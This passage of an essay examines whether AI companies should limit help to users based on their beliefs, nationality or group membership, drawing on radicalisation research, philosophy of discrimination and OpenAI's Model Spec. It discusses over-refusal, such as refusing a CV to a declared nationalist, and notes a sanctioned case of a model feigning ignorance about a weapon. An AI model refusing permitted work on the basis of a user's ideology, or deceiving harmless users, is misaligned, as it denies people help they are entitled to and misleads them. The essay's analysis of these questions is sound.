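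A supporter of restrictions can point out that a believer is about 100 times as likely as a non-believer to be a plotter. Once someone has made a dangerous request, knowing that they hold the belief also raises the probability that they are a plotter from one in three to near certainty. A company that refused on principle to consider belief would be ignoring strong evidence.

An opponent can reply that barring believers would wrong 99,950 people and still miss half the plotters. The request alone is far better evidence of a plot than the belief alone. A company should also refuse to explain how to bomb a station whether the chance that the user is a plotter is 33 percent or 96 percent, so the belief doesn't change that decision. The belief matters more in deciding whom to report to the police. If the company reported everyone who made the request, two-thirds of them would be harmless. If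 it reported only the believers among them, nearly all would be plotters, but it would miss the 25 other plotters who made the request.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Harmless extremists may talk about bombs more than other people do, because they are angry or like to shock. If they made the request 100 times as often as other harmless users, about 100 of them would make it, and the chance that an extremist who made it was a plotter would fall from 96 percent to 20 percent. Non-believers who made the request would also have about a 20 percent chance of being plotters, so knowing whether a requester held the belief would not help identify plotters.

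The type of request matters too. Suppose half the plotters and one in every 100 harmless users ask for help finding a software flaw. A believer who asks would have only about a 2.4 percent chance of being a plotter, so refusing all such believers would turn away about 40 harmless people for each plotter.

The example so far assumes the company knows exactly who holds the belief, but in practice it would have to guess from conversations. Software that classified 95 percent of believers and 95 percent of everyone else correctly would flag 95,000 believers and 495,000 other people, so about 84 percent of those flagged would not be extremists. If the ban were known, plotters would also learn to hide their opinions, and the company would lose the evidence that made the combination so informative.

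A belief-based restriction is easiest to defend when the possible harm is enormous and harmless people lose little. If one plotter could start a pandemic, it might seem reasonable to deny 100,000 people who share a belief help with modifying viruses, since few of them would ever want it. But if another 50 plotters didn't hold that belief, they would keep their access. Requiring a biosafety credential from everyone who asks for this help would hinder both groups of plotters without the company needing to know what anyone believed.

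### What research shows about opinion and violence

In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko describe opinion and action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through those who sympathise and those who justify violence, to those who feel personally obliged to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law for the cause, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels, and someone high on one pyramid is not necessarily high on the other.

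McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. Polls suggested that about 50,000 Muslim adults in the United States, and about 50,000 in Britain, thought suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was at least sometimes justified, while perhaps hundreds of jihadists acted. ProSocial World's *Extremist violence has its roots in morality not ideology* gives American figures of about 100,000 believers and fewer than 1,000 people regarded as security threats.

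These are rough comparisons between polls and counts, and nobody followed the 50,000 people to see what they did. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) also puts the share who turn violent below 1 percent, but it cites McCauley and Moskalenko, so it is not independent confirmation. The invented example used 0.05 percent, but even at 1 percent, a ban on believers would exclude 99 harmless people for each violent one.

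The assumption that half the plotters lack the belief is more doubtful. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that many people without radical ideas join in violence for revenge or status, to escape their problems, or because someone they love is already involved. But Wolfowicz and colleagues think radical beliefs probably underlie almost all terrorism. If 95 of the 100 plotters held the belief, a ban would miss only five, which would answer one of the main objections to it. It would still exclude 99,905 harmless people, over 1,000 for each plotter it excluded.

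Wolfowicz and colleagues combined the results of 127 studies to find which personal characteristics and circumstances are associated with radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They measured each association as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Fact about the person | Correlation with violent radical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Previous imprisonment | 0.63 |
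| Being male | 0.39 |
| Recent job loss | 0.37 |
| Criminal history | 0.35 |
| Online contact with extremists | 0.31 |
| Radical attitudes | 0.30 |
| Being an immigrant | 0.05, not statistically significant |
| Religious conversion | 0.01, not statistically significant |

Radical attitudes are correlated with violence, as supporters of restrictions claim. But being male is more strongly correlated with it, and nobody proposes restricting men's access to AI. Being an immigrant is only weakly correlated with violence, which also counts against treating nationality as a sign of danger, although immigrant status and nationality are different things. Past crime, which is conduct rather than opinion, predicts violence at least as well as radical attitudes do.

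The exact figures are uncertain because the one for imprisonment comes from only two estimates, and results for most other factors varied widely between studies. The behaviour included illegal acts less serious than terrorism, so a correlation of 0.30 can't simply replace the invented numbers. Most studies also questioned people only once, which makes it hard to tell whether the attitudes came before the behaviour.

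Comparing violent and non-violent people who share a cause is more informative, but Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why does radicalization usually not lead to terrorist violence* notes that researchers had hardly done so until recently. McCauley and Moskalenko describe an early attempt by Bartlett, Birdwell and King, who compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals. Both groups distrusted the government and hated its foreign policy, but the non-violent radicals were more likely to have joined political protests and studied at university. The sample is small, but it suggests that a company screening for angry, politically active users would often flag non-violent ones.

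The newest large survey suggests that a person's ideology matters less than their attitude to violence. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries and tested 12 known risk factors together to see which still mattered after accounting for the others. Three consistently did: finding moral excuses for violence, an obsessive commitment to a cause, and a feeling that one's own group suffers discrimination. The pattern was similar across ideologies, so a company that barred everyone with a particular ideology would be restricting people for the wrong belief.

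The third factor suggests that a ban could backfire, because it would give a group's members a real grievance. The survey can't establish this, because it measured willingness to use violence at only one point in time. The link with discrimination was also weaker among 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. McCauley and Moskalenko likewise warn that treating ideas as the threat can produce a backlash. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026), they recommend encouraging non-violent activism. Such activism would be harder for a movement whose members had lost ordinary tools for writing and organising.

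McCauley and Moskalenko also suggest that means and opportunity may do more than motive to explain who acts. Humam al-Balawi posted violent jihadist messages for months but did not act on them until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan, where he got the chance to bomb a CIA base across the border in Afghanistan. An AI company has little control over people's motives, but it can control some of the means without finding out what people believe.

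### What makes discrimination wrong?

Statistics can show how many harmless people a rule would exclude, but not whether the rule wrongs them. Philosophers often define discrimination neutrally, as disadvantaging someone because of a trait, and then ask what makes some cases wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Discrimination* describes three main answers.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish political philosopher, argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, especially to people who are already badly off. Small acts of discrimination can add up. Losing access to one chatbot may be a nuisance, but if every leading AI company barred the same group, its members could struggle to find work. This account has trouble explaining why discrimination seems wrong even when it does no harm. If a man fires a woman because he dislikes women, and she soon finds a better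 job, he still seems to have wronged her.

Benjamin Eidelson can explain that case because he thinks the wrong lies in disrespect, and the man gave her interests too little weight, however well things turned out for her. Eidelson also thinks that respecting people as individuals means taking account of their choices. On that view, a company can still use statistics, but it shouldn't ignore years of harmless conversations because of where someone was born. Critics reply that bad motives show bad character, not that the act itself is wrong.

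Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. To demean people, an act must express, in its social context, that they are worth less than others, and whoever does it must have power over them, as an AI company has over its users. A rule against Muslim customers would be demeaning because it would recall a long history of contempt. A rule against customers whose surnames begin with S would only be silly, because there is no such history behind it. Some philosophers doubt that what a rule expresses matters apart from the harm this does or the disrespect behind it.

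Schauer's question is different, because he asks when a generalisation is good enough to use. Applied to AI access, the four approaches give these results:

| Approach | Nationality | Membership | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schauer: is the generalisation sound? | Rarely, since a passport says little about intentions | Often for a small group organised for violence, seldom for a large movement | Real but weak, since almost all believers are harmless |
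| Lippert-Rasmussen: whom does it harm? | People who can seldom change it and may have few other services | Members, who may lose far more than dangerous help | Believers, and others who hide their opinions |
| Eidelson: does it respect the individual? | It ignores everything the person has chosen to do | It can, if the company looks at the member's own role | It notices what people think but not their decision to remain peaceful |
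| Hellman: does it demean? | Yes, if it marks foreigners as suspect; a neutral licensing rule may not | Less so if it condemns what the group does | Yes, if it marks believers as unfit to take part in society |

A ban on everyone with an extremist belief does badly on all four. Narrower rules are harder to judge. Suppose people with one country's passport did misuse AI more often. Schauer might allow a small extra check on them if the evidence was good, though he was wary of generalising by race or ethnicity even when the statistics were accurate. Eidelson would ask whether the company had ignored better evidence about each person. On Hellman's account, a private check for access to a few dangerous capabilities would be much less demeaning than a public ban.

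Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, doubts that any single account of wrongful discrimination can explain every case, and thinks the main accounts explain discrimination by algorithms less well. An AI model has no motives in the ordinary sense, so it is hard to find disrespect when the model accidentally refuses conservatives more often than other users. The harm can be just as real, though, and a company that knows about the pattern and does nothing about it can be disrespectful even if the model can't.

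### Does it matter whether someone chose the trait?

Penalising people for something they did not choose, such as their place of birth, seems especially unfair, but penalising them for something they could change, such as a belief, can also seem unfair. Most people think it wrong to refuse service to Catholics or married women, who could in principle leave the church or get divorced. Britain's Equality Act protects nine characteristics, and Simpson counts five of them as matters of choice, including religion, marriage and pregnancy.

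The philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that people have a right to make some decisions without having to weigh the penalties others might attach to them, so a belief can be an unfair ground for restriction even if it is chosen. If a Catholic could get her account back by leaving the church, that would make the ban worse, because it would pressure her to give up her faith. Beliefs are also only partly chosen. People can choose what to read and whom to listen to, but they can't simply decide to find an argument convincing.

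Choice matters more as evidence of a person's intentions than as a reason they deserve to be penalized. Being born in Tehran reveals nothing about what someone intends, but a decision last month to join an armed group reveals quite a lot. A company can give weight to that decision without claiming that people deserve to suffer for every choice they make.

### Is active membership of a violent group belief or conduct?

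Joining a group is an act, and people sometimes do it before they share the group's beliefs. McCauley and Moskalenko cite research by Marc Sageman on people who joined militant groups through friends or relatives and became radical only afterwards. Membership can therefore indicate a person's conduct better than their beliefs.

But the word "member" covers very different people. One may have signed up to an online forum years ago and never returned. Another may pay dues to a party because he likes its housing policy, though the party also has an armed wing. A third may recruit fighters, carry messages or watch possible targets. The psychologist John Horgan found that people often move gradually from legal activism to small supporting jobs like these, and only then to shooting or planting bombs. The recruiter is already taking part in the violence, even if he never fires a gun, so restricting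 him is a response to his conduct.

Restricting the other two would be the kind of guilt by association the Supreme Court rejected in *Elfbrandt*. Before a company treats membership as conduct, it should have good evidence that the group itself uses or organises violence, and that the person currently does something to help. A name on a leaked list, like the one Airbnb used, doesn't show what the person does or whether they are still involved.

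Some active members remain hard to judge. A teenager who cooks for an armed group because his brother brought him there helps it fight, but he may have had little choice and may want to leave. His role would justify refusing to help him supply the camp, but it would be a much weaker reason to refuse to tell him how to get home.

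## How should a model respond when a user reveals an ideology?

When a user reveals an ideology, the model should usually keep helping as it would have otherwise. It may choose different examples or a different tone because of the ideology, but it shouldn't be less accurate, do worse work or be less willing to help. A stated plan to hurt someone should make it less willing to help, whatever the user believes.

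### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI says they do not yet fully do so. OpenAI has updated the October 2025 version at least twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. Many of the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers. The notes list no changes to the passages on fairness, extremism or politics, although both updates included small edits that OpenAI did not specify.

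Each instruction has a level of authority. Nobody can override a root instruction. Users can override a user-level instruction, but only explicitly. Even hints, such as the user's tone or history, can override a guideline.

None of these instructions is specifically about users who hold a political belief. At root level, OpenAI tells models to ignore irrelevant details and not to discriminate on the basis of "demographic details or protected traits". Its example is a proof of Pythagoras' theorem, which should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The passage is mainly about decisions a model helps users make about other people. Like Anthropic's usage policy, it doesn't list political opinion.

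Another root instruction gives users with unpopular opinions better protection by telling models never to refuse a request unless a rule requires it. No rule requires a model to turn away socialists or nationalists, so refusing to help one of them with a CV would break OpenAI's instructions. The company bases this instruction on intellectual freedom, "the freedom to have, hear, and discuss ideas". It worries that models could shut some viewpoints out of public life by repeating the same refusal across a huge number of conversations. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) had already promised users the freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions".

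OpenAI's passage on extremism comes closest to addressing a user who reveals an ideology. OpenAI forbids models to praise, endorse or aid extremist agendas that promote violence. But it also says a model should discourage, without lecturing, a user who is thinking of joining Islamic State because the group claims to defend traditions. In OpenAI's sample reply, the model keeps talking to the user. It mentions the group's violence and the legal risks, and suggests talking to someone the user trusts. However, it doesn't ask which traditions the user has in mind, which is probably where a useful conversation would start.

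| What the user reveals | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
|---|---|
| An opinion on a disputed question | Keep the facts the same, and not change its stance just to agree |
| Pride in being Black, Asian or white | Respond equally warmly |
| Interest in joining a violent group | Discourage it without lecturing |
| A plan to commit a crime | Refuse to help with it, even if the same help would otherwise be fine |
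| Being between 13 and 17 | Apply extra protections |

The last row shows that OpenAI is willing to write rules based on who the user is. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) bases its rules for teenagers on their developmental needs. The company has published no similar argument for treating adults differently because of their politics.

### Four possible rules

A developer could tell a model to ignore who the user is and judge each request as if it came from a stranger who gave no explanation. The best argument for this rule is that anyone can check it with a persona test, since any consistent difference in the model's answers would be a fault. Users would also gain nothing by lying about themselves. But the model would have to ignore a user's kidney disease when recommending a painkiller, even though some common painkillers can harm people with that condition.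 It would also have to ignore a man's statement that he wants to kill his ex-wife when he asks what time her office closes.

An unlock-only rule would let facts about users get them more help than a stranger would receive, but never less. Users would then have no reason to hide their politics or religion. The rule suits vetted-access schemes, where a company checks the facts before it unlocks anything. It works badly when the only evidence is the conversation, since anyone can claim to be a toxicologist. It also fails when a user says she is 14 and asks for erotic role-play, because the model could not offer her less than it offers an anonymous adult.

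A model could instead react only to what users say they intend to do. OpenAI takes this approach to crime. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it, unless the user says they need it to buy enough explosives to build the bomb. The formula is in any school textbook, but OpenAI wants the model to refuse in that case because helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

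The best argument for refusing only when a user states a harmful intention is that intentions directly affect the risk of harm, and few people falsely claim to have harmful ones. But a model following this rule would still answer a user who praises a recent attack on an electricity substation, uploads photographs of another substation's fence and asks which parts the cameras can't see.

Finally, a model could weigh the whole context, including the user's identity, tone, earlier messages and apparent purpose. The best argument for this is that words often mean little by themselves. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The user never mentions suicide, but the model should recognise the danger and offer support. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes an earlier version of the document as a set of deontological rules,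 meaning rules to be followed regardless of the results in a particular case. Such rules couldn't list every sentence that becomes worrying after someone loses a job, so the model still needs judgement.

Relying on a model's judgement can also allow prejudice to affect its answers. Suppose a chemistry student mentions Friday prayers and then asks why some fertilisers can explode. Nothing in the conversation suggests that the student is planning an attack, but a model that has learned to associate Islam with terrorism may respond as if something did. The student would find it hard to prove that mentioning prayers affected the answer, because the model could have relied on something else in the conversation.

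### Six cases

The table applies each rule to the same six cases. The first three involve one man, who has told the model that he is a white nationalist.

| Case | Ignore identity | Unlock only | Stated intention | Whole context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White nationalist wants help with a CV | Helps | Helps | Helps | Should help, but might do it less well |
| He asks for a recruitment leaflet | Refuses, as for anyone | Refuses, as for anyone | Refuses, as for anyone | Refuses, as for anyone |
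| He asks a general chemistry question with dangerous uses | Answers in general terms | Answers in general terms | Answers in general terms | Answers in general terms unless the conversation suggests a plan |
| A user says he wants to hurt someone | Ignores the threat in later requests | Gives no guidance, since a wish is not an identity | Refuses anything that would help him do it | Does the same, but can recognise a joke |
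| A self-described doctor asks about doses | Gives the standard answer | Gives more detail on an unchecked claim | Gives the standard answer | Gives a more technical answer unless something seems wrong |
| A party activist asks for a speech | Writes it | Writes it | Writes it | Should write it, but might favour one party |

#### The CV

Refusing to help with the CV would not make the man less of a nationalist, and it might leave him out of work. If he spent two years organising events for his movement, the model can help him describe that work truthfully, as it would for a trade-union organiser. It should refuse to invent another job to cover those years, whoever asks.

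Even a prejudiced request may contain a task worth helping with. When a user wants a flatmate advert that excludes white people, OpenAI tells the model to write the advert without the exclusion. If that user deserves help with the rest of the advert, a man whose CV contains nothing objectionable has a stronger claim to help.

#### The leaflet

The model should refuse to write the leaflet no matter who asks, because the problem is its content. If the movement promotes violence, OpenAI's rule on extremism applies. If the movement says it rejects violence, the model still can't write a leaflet that demeans people of another race. The model should also refuse a history teacher who wants a convincing new leaflet for a lesson, although it may quote real propaganda and explain why it is harmful.

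The model can offer different alternatives to different users instead. When someone asks for a pamphlet recruiting for Islamic State, OpenAI wants the model to offer a general explanation of how such pamphlets work, the warning signs of radicalisation and some ways to counter the message. The teacher could use all of this, but the recruiter has no use for counter-messages, and an explanation of what makes pamphlets effective might help him a little.

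Requests to edit text are harder to judge than requests to write it. OpenAI lets models translate, summarise or correct some text that they couldn't write from scratch, because the user already has it. Read literally, this rule seems to allow a model to correct the grammar of a leaflet that the nationalist wrote himself. A content moderator might need help with the same leaflet to decide whether to remove it. The model could refuse the nationalist without considering his beliefs, because he has said he wants to distribute the leaflet. A content-based rule would also work fairly well. Under that rule, the model could translate or summarise the leaflet for any user but would refuse to make it more persuasive.

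#### The chemistry question

Suppose the man asks why farmers must store ammonium nitrate fertiliser away from fuel. The model should explain that the mixture can explode, since this is ordinary safety information. OpenAI tells models to give factual answers to questions with both harmful and legitimate uses, but to leave out step-by-step instructions or calculations that would increase the risk. It allows no exception for educational or historical purposes, so the same limit applies to a farmer and a white nationalist.

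If the man had said earlier that he wanted to blow up a mosque, the model should refuse even the general question. But his ideology alone is much too weak as evidence to justify a refusal. The model should still notice if his questions become more specific, as it should with the farmer.

#### The wish to hurt someone

When a user says "I want to shoot someone" without asking for anything, OpenAI prefers a reply that offers support and suggests talking to somebody. A flat refusal would make no sense because there is no request to refuse. The worst reply would ask whether the user already has a gun or wants advice on getting one.

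If a user threatens someone and then asks for that person's address, the model should refuse. It should also refuse anything else that could help him carry out the threat, and keep doing so in later messages. It can still help with unrelated requests, such as a pasta recipe. The model needs to consider context to reliably recognise that someone who says they could murder a colleague for leaving dirty cups in the sink isn't making a threat.

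OpenAI tells its models not to act as law enforcers, so a model shouldn't decide on its own to call the police. The company separately uses automated monitoring and, after a human review, may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

#### The doctor

A model should tell anyone who asks the maximum daily dose of a common drug, with the usual warnings, whether or not they say they are a doctor. A user's claim to be a doctor is a good reason to use technical language and discuss how kidney function affects the dose, but not to explain how much of the drug would kill someone without being detected. If the user also seems suicidal, the model should respond to that danger even if the claim is true, since doctors can be suicidal too.

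OpenAI tells models to give medical information without the definitive advice that a licensed professional should provide. This instruction has developer-level authority, so a hospital that builds its own tool on OpenAI's models can change it for its staff. The hospital knows who its doctors are, so its permission is a much better reason to lift the restriction than a user's claim in a chat to be a doctor.

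#### The speech

OpenAI lets its models write a persuasive speech for any candidate, as long as the speech is for a broad audience. The models may not target a particular person or demographic group to manipulate political views. An activist from any party should therefore be able to get a speech for a public meeting, but not one designed to exploit the money worries of voters aged 18 to 25.

A fair test would swap the parties in a request and compare the quality of the responses as well as the refusals. If one activist gets a rousing speech and the other gets a dull one with three paragraphs of caveats, the model has treated them differently. Activists may also face limits on use that the model can't detect. In October 2025, OpenAI said that its usage policies prohibited campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale. A single speech might cause no concern, but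 the company could act against an account that produced thousands of them.

None of the four rules handles all six cases well, so a developer would have to combine them. The model could first judge the content of the request, refuse help that would serve a stated plan to do harm, and reserve the most dangerous capabilities for users with verified credentials. It could use context to interpret ambiguous requests. A user's ideology would then not need to affect the model's willingness to help in any of the six cases.

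### Changing the tone or changing the answer

Many people want a model to adapt to them. A Catholic who asks for wedding readings may be glad to get Bible passages without having to ask for them, and a farmer may understand inflation better through diesel prices than through office rents. Adaptation becomes a problem when it changes what the user learns, how well the model does the work, or whether it will do the work at all.

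OpenAI's levels of authority make roughly this distinction. Its instructions about a professional tone are guidelines, so a model may adjust its tone based on hints about what the user prefers. Its instructions to take an objective point of view and not to flatter users are at user level, so users can ask for a one-sided answer, but the model shouldn't give one just because it has guessed their politics. In one example, a frustrated user says he doesn't want to hear both sides, and the model agrees to frame things from his perspective for the rest of the conversation. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI adds that personalisation should never override instructions above guideline level.

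Suppose a libertarian and a trade unionist both ask whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. The model could discuss freedom of contract with the libertarian and bargaining power with the unionist, but it should give both the same estimates of job losses and the same doubts about those estimates. Experiments with invented liberal and conservative users have shown that several current models fail this kind of test.

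Examples can mislead even when every fact is correct. If the libertarian hears only about shops that closed and the unionist only about shops that kept all their staff, they will form different beliefs about the economy. OpenAI counts selective emphasis as a form of steering, which it forbids. A developer could check for it by giving each answer to a separate group of neutral readers and asking both groups how many jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy. If the groups give different numbers, the model has changed the substance of its answer as well as the tone.

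A model needs a different kind of tact when a user rejects a well-established fact, as in OpenAI's example of someone who insists that the Earth is flat. The model should say that the scientific consensus disagrees, then stop arguing if the user isn't interested. It can then help with his next question without having agreed with him or lectured him.

### Guesses and memories

People reveal their politics and religion without meaning to, and a model may infer them from something as slight as a favourite football team. Acting on such a guess is worse than acting on what the user has stated, because the guess may be wrong and the user has no chance to correct it.

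OpenAI discourages some guesses of this kind. If a user on a video call is wearing traditional clothes and asks for dinner ideas, the model should ask what food they like instead of suggesting recipes from the culture it thinks they belong to. Someone who says he is proud to be white should get the same friendly question about what he celebrates as someone who says he is proud to be Black. That way, the model doesn't treat a remark about identity as a declaration of white nationalism.

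Other inferences are useful. If a user in the United States asks whether all lives matter, OpenAI wants the model to say yes and mention that people have used the phrase to reject the Black Lives Matter movement. If someone asks the same question in Korean, the model should leave out the American background. The language is a reasonable clue to what the question means, though a Korean speaker in Los Angeles might have wanted the background. The user can correct that mistake with one follow-up question, but a mistake about whether someone is an extremist could do much more harm.

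Some AI systems keep facts about a user from one conversation to the next, which makes these mistakes last longer. OpenAI approves of a model that remembers a user supports the San Francisco Giants baseball team and uses this to interpret a question about "giants". It also approves of a model that remembers a user is saving for a house and mentions this before writing a resignation letter. In both examples, the stored fact helps the user with something they want.

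Remembering a user's ideology seldom helps in this way. If a past conversation includes a defense of a violent movement, the user may have changed his mind since, been writing a novel, or lent his laptop to a cousin. The model might use that conversation to interpret a chemistry question six months later, when he may no longer remember it. Storing his supposed ideology could also expose him if a government demanded the company's records or a thief stole them.

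Models should not store political or religious labels that they have only inferred. If a user asks a model to remember that she is a Quaker, it can do so and use the fact when she wants a reading for a funeral. She should be able to see and delete the entry. The case for remembering a threat is stronger, because otherwise the person who made it could start a new conversation and ask for the victim's address. But an apparent threat may be a joke or a line from a play, so a person should review it before it affects the user's account for long.

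### Should the model explain its refusal?

If a model declines a request because of something the user disclosed, it should normally say so. The user can then correct a misunderstanding, for example by explaining that an apparent threat was a character's line in a script. A user who is told only "I can't help with that" may wrongly conclude that the whole subject is off limits.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes wide access to AI as the best path forward. OpenAI also argues there that fairness depends partly on people understanding "how and why AI is treating them the way it is", so that they can question it. This is a reason to explain individual refusals as well as publish general rules.

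OpenAI's instructions on refusals only partly achieve this. Usually the model should briefly explain why it can't answer in full and then help as much as it safely can. But when a user openly states a criminal purpose, OpenAI prefers a plain refusal. The sample reply to the would-be bomb builder declines to calculate quantities of explosives and doesn't mention his plan. When a local law forces a model to leave something out, however, OpenAI requires it to say what kind of information is missing and why.

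Explaining a refusal could teach a dangerous user which sentence to delete from his request, though he could probably work that out by deleting sentences until he got an answer. An explanation can also sound like an accusation, especially if the model has misunderstood him. A short explanation avoids most of this problem: "You said you want to hurt your brother, so I won't help you find him." The model doesn't need to add that violence is wrong.

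Having to give the reason for a refusal also helps test whether it is a good one. A model could tell the nationalist that it won't write his leaflet because the leaflet demeans people, but it would sound absurd telling him that it won't format his CV because of his opinions on immigration. If a developer would be embarrassed for users to see the true reason for a refusal, the refusal is probably a mistake.

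A model can't always explain a refusal. If a separate filter blocked the answer, the model can only guess why. OpenAI also permits concealment in rare cases. If someone lists chemicals and steps to find out whether they would make a weapon, a refusal could confirm that they would, so OpenAI wants the model to say that it doesn't know of any use for them. OpenAI classes this as a lie of omission. It may be justified for a chemical weapon, but a harmless user has no way to know that the answer is false. Models should never feign ignorance to avoid an awkward conversation about someone's politics.

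### Does the rule just teach people to lie?

If a model withholds help because of what users disclose, they have a reason to disclose less. A man who loses help after announcing a plan can open a new conversation and leave the plan out. For a similar reason, OpenAI tells models not to write political persuasion tailored to a user's own age and family, even when the user asks for it. Anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

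OpenAI also tells models never to ask about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. Such a question would make an innocent person feel accused, and a dangerous person would give whatever answer gets them help. The model can still ask what a user needs when the answer would help it do the task better.

The usual reply is that many people who mean harm are careless. They may be angry, drunk or unaware that the model will refuse, and some won't think to try again. A rule that stops only these people is still worth having if it barely burdens everyone else. Refusing to help with stated plans to do harm meets that condition, because the harmless people it affects are mainly novelists and people making jokes, and the model can usually recognize them from context.

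The same reply is much weaker for a rule against helping declared extremists, since nearly everyone affected by the rule would be harmless. The model would also have fewer conversations like the one with the user who was thinking about joining Islamic State. The model can talk him out of it only if he feels able to mention it, and he is less likely to mention it if he has heard that people who say such things lose access.
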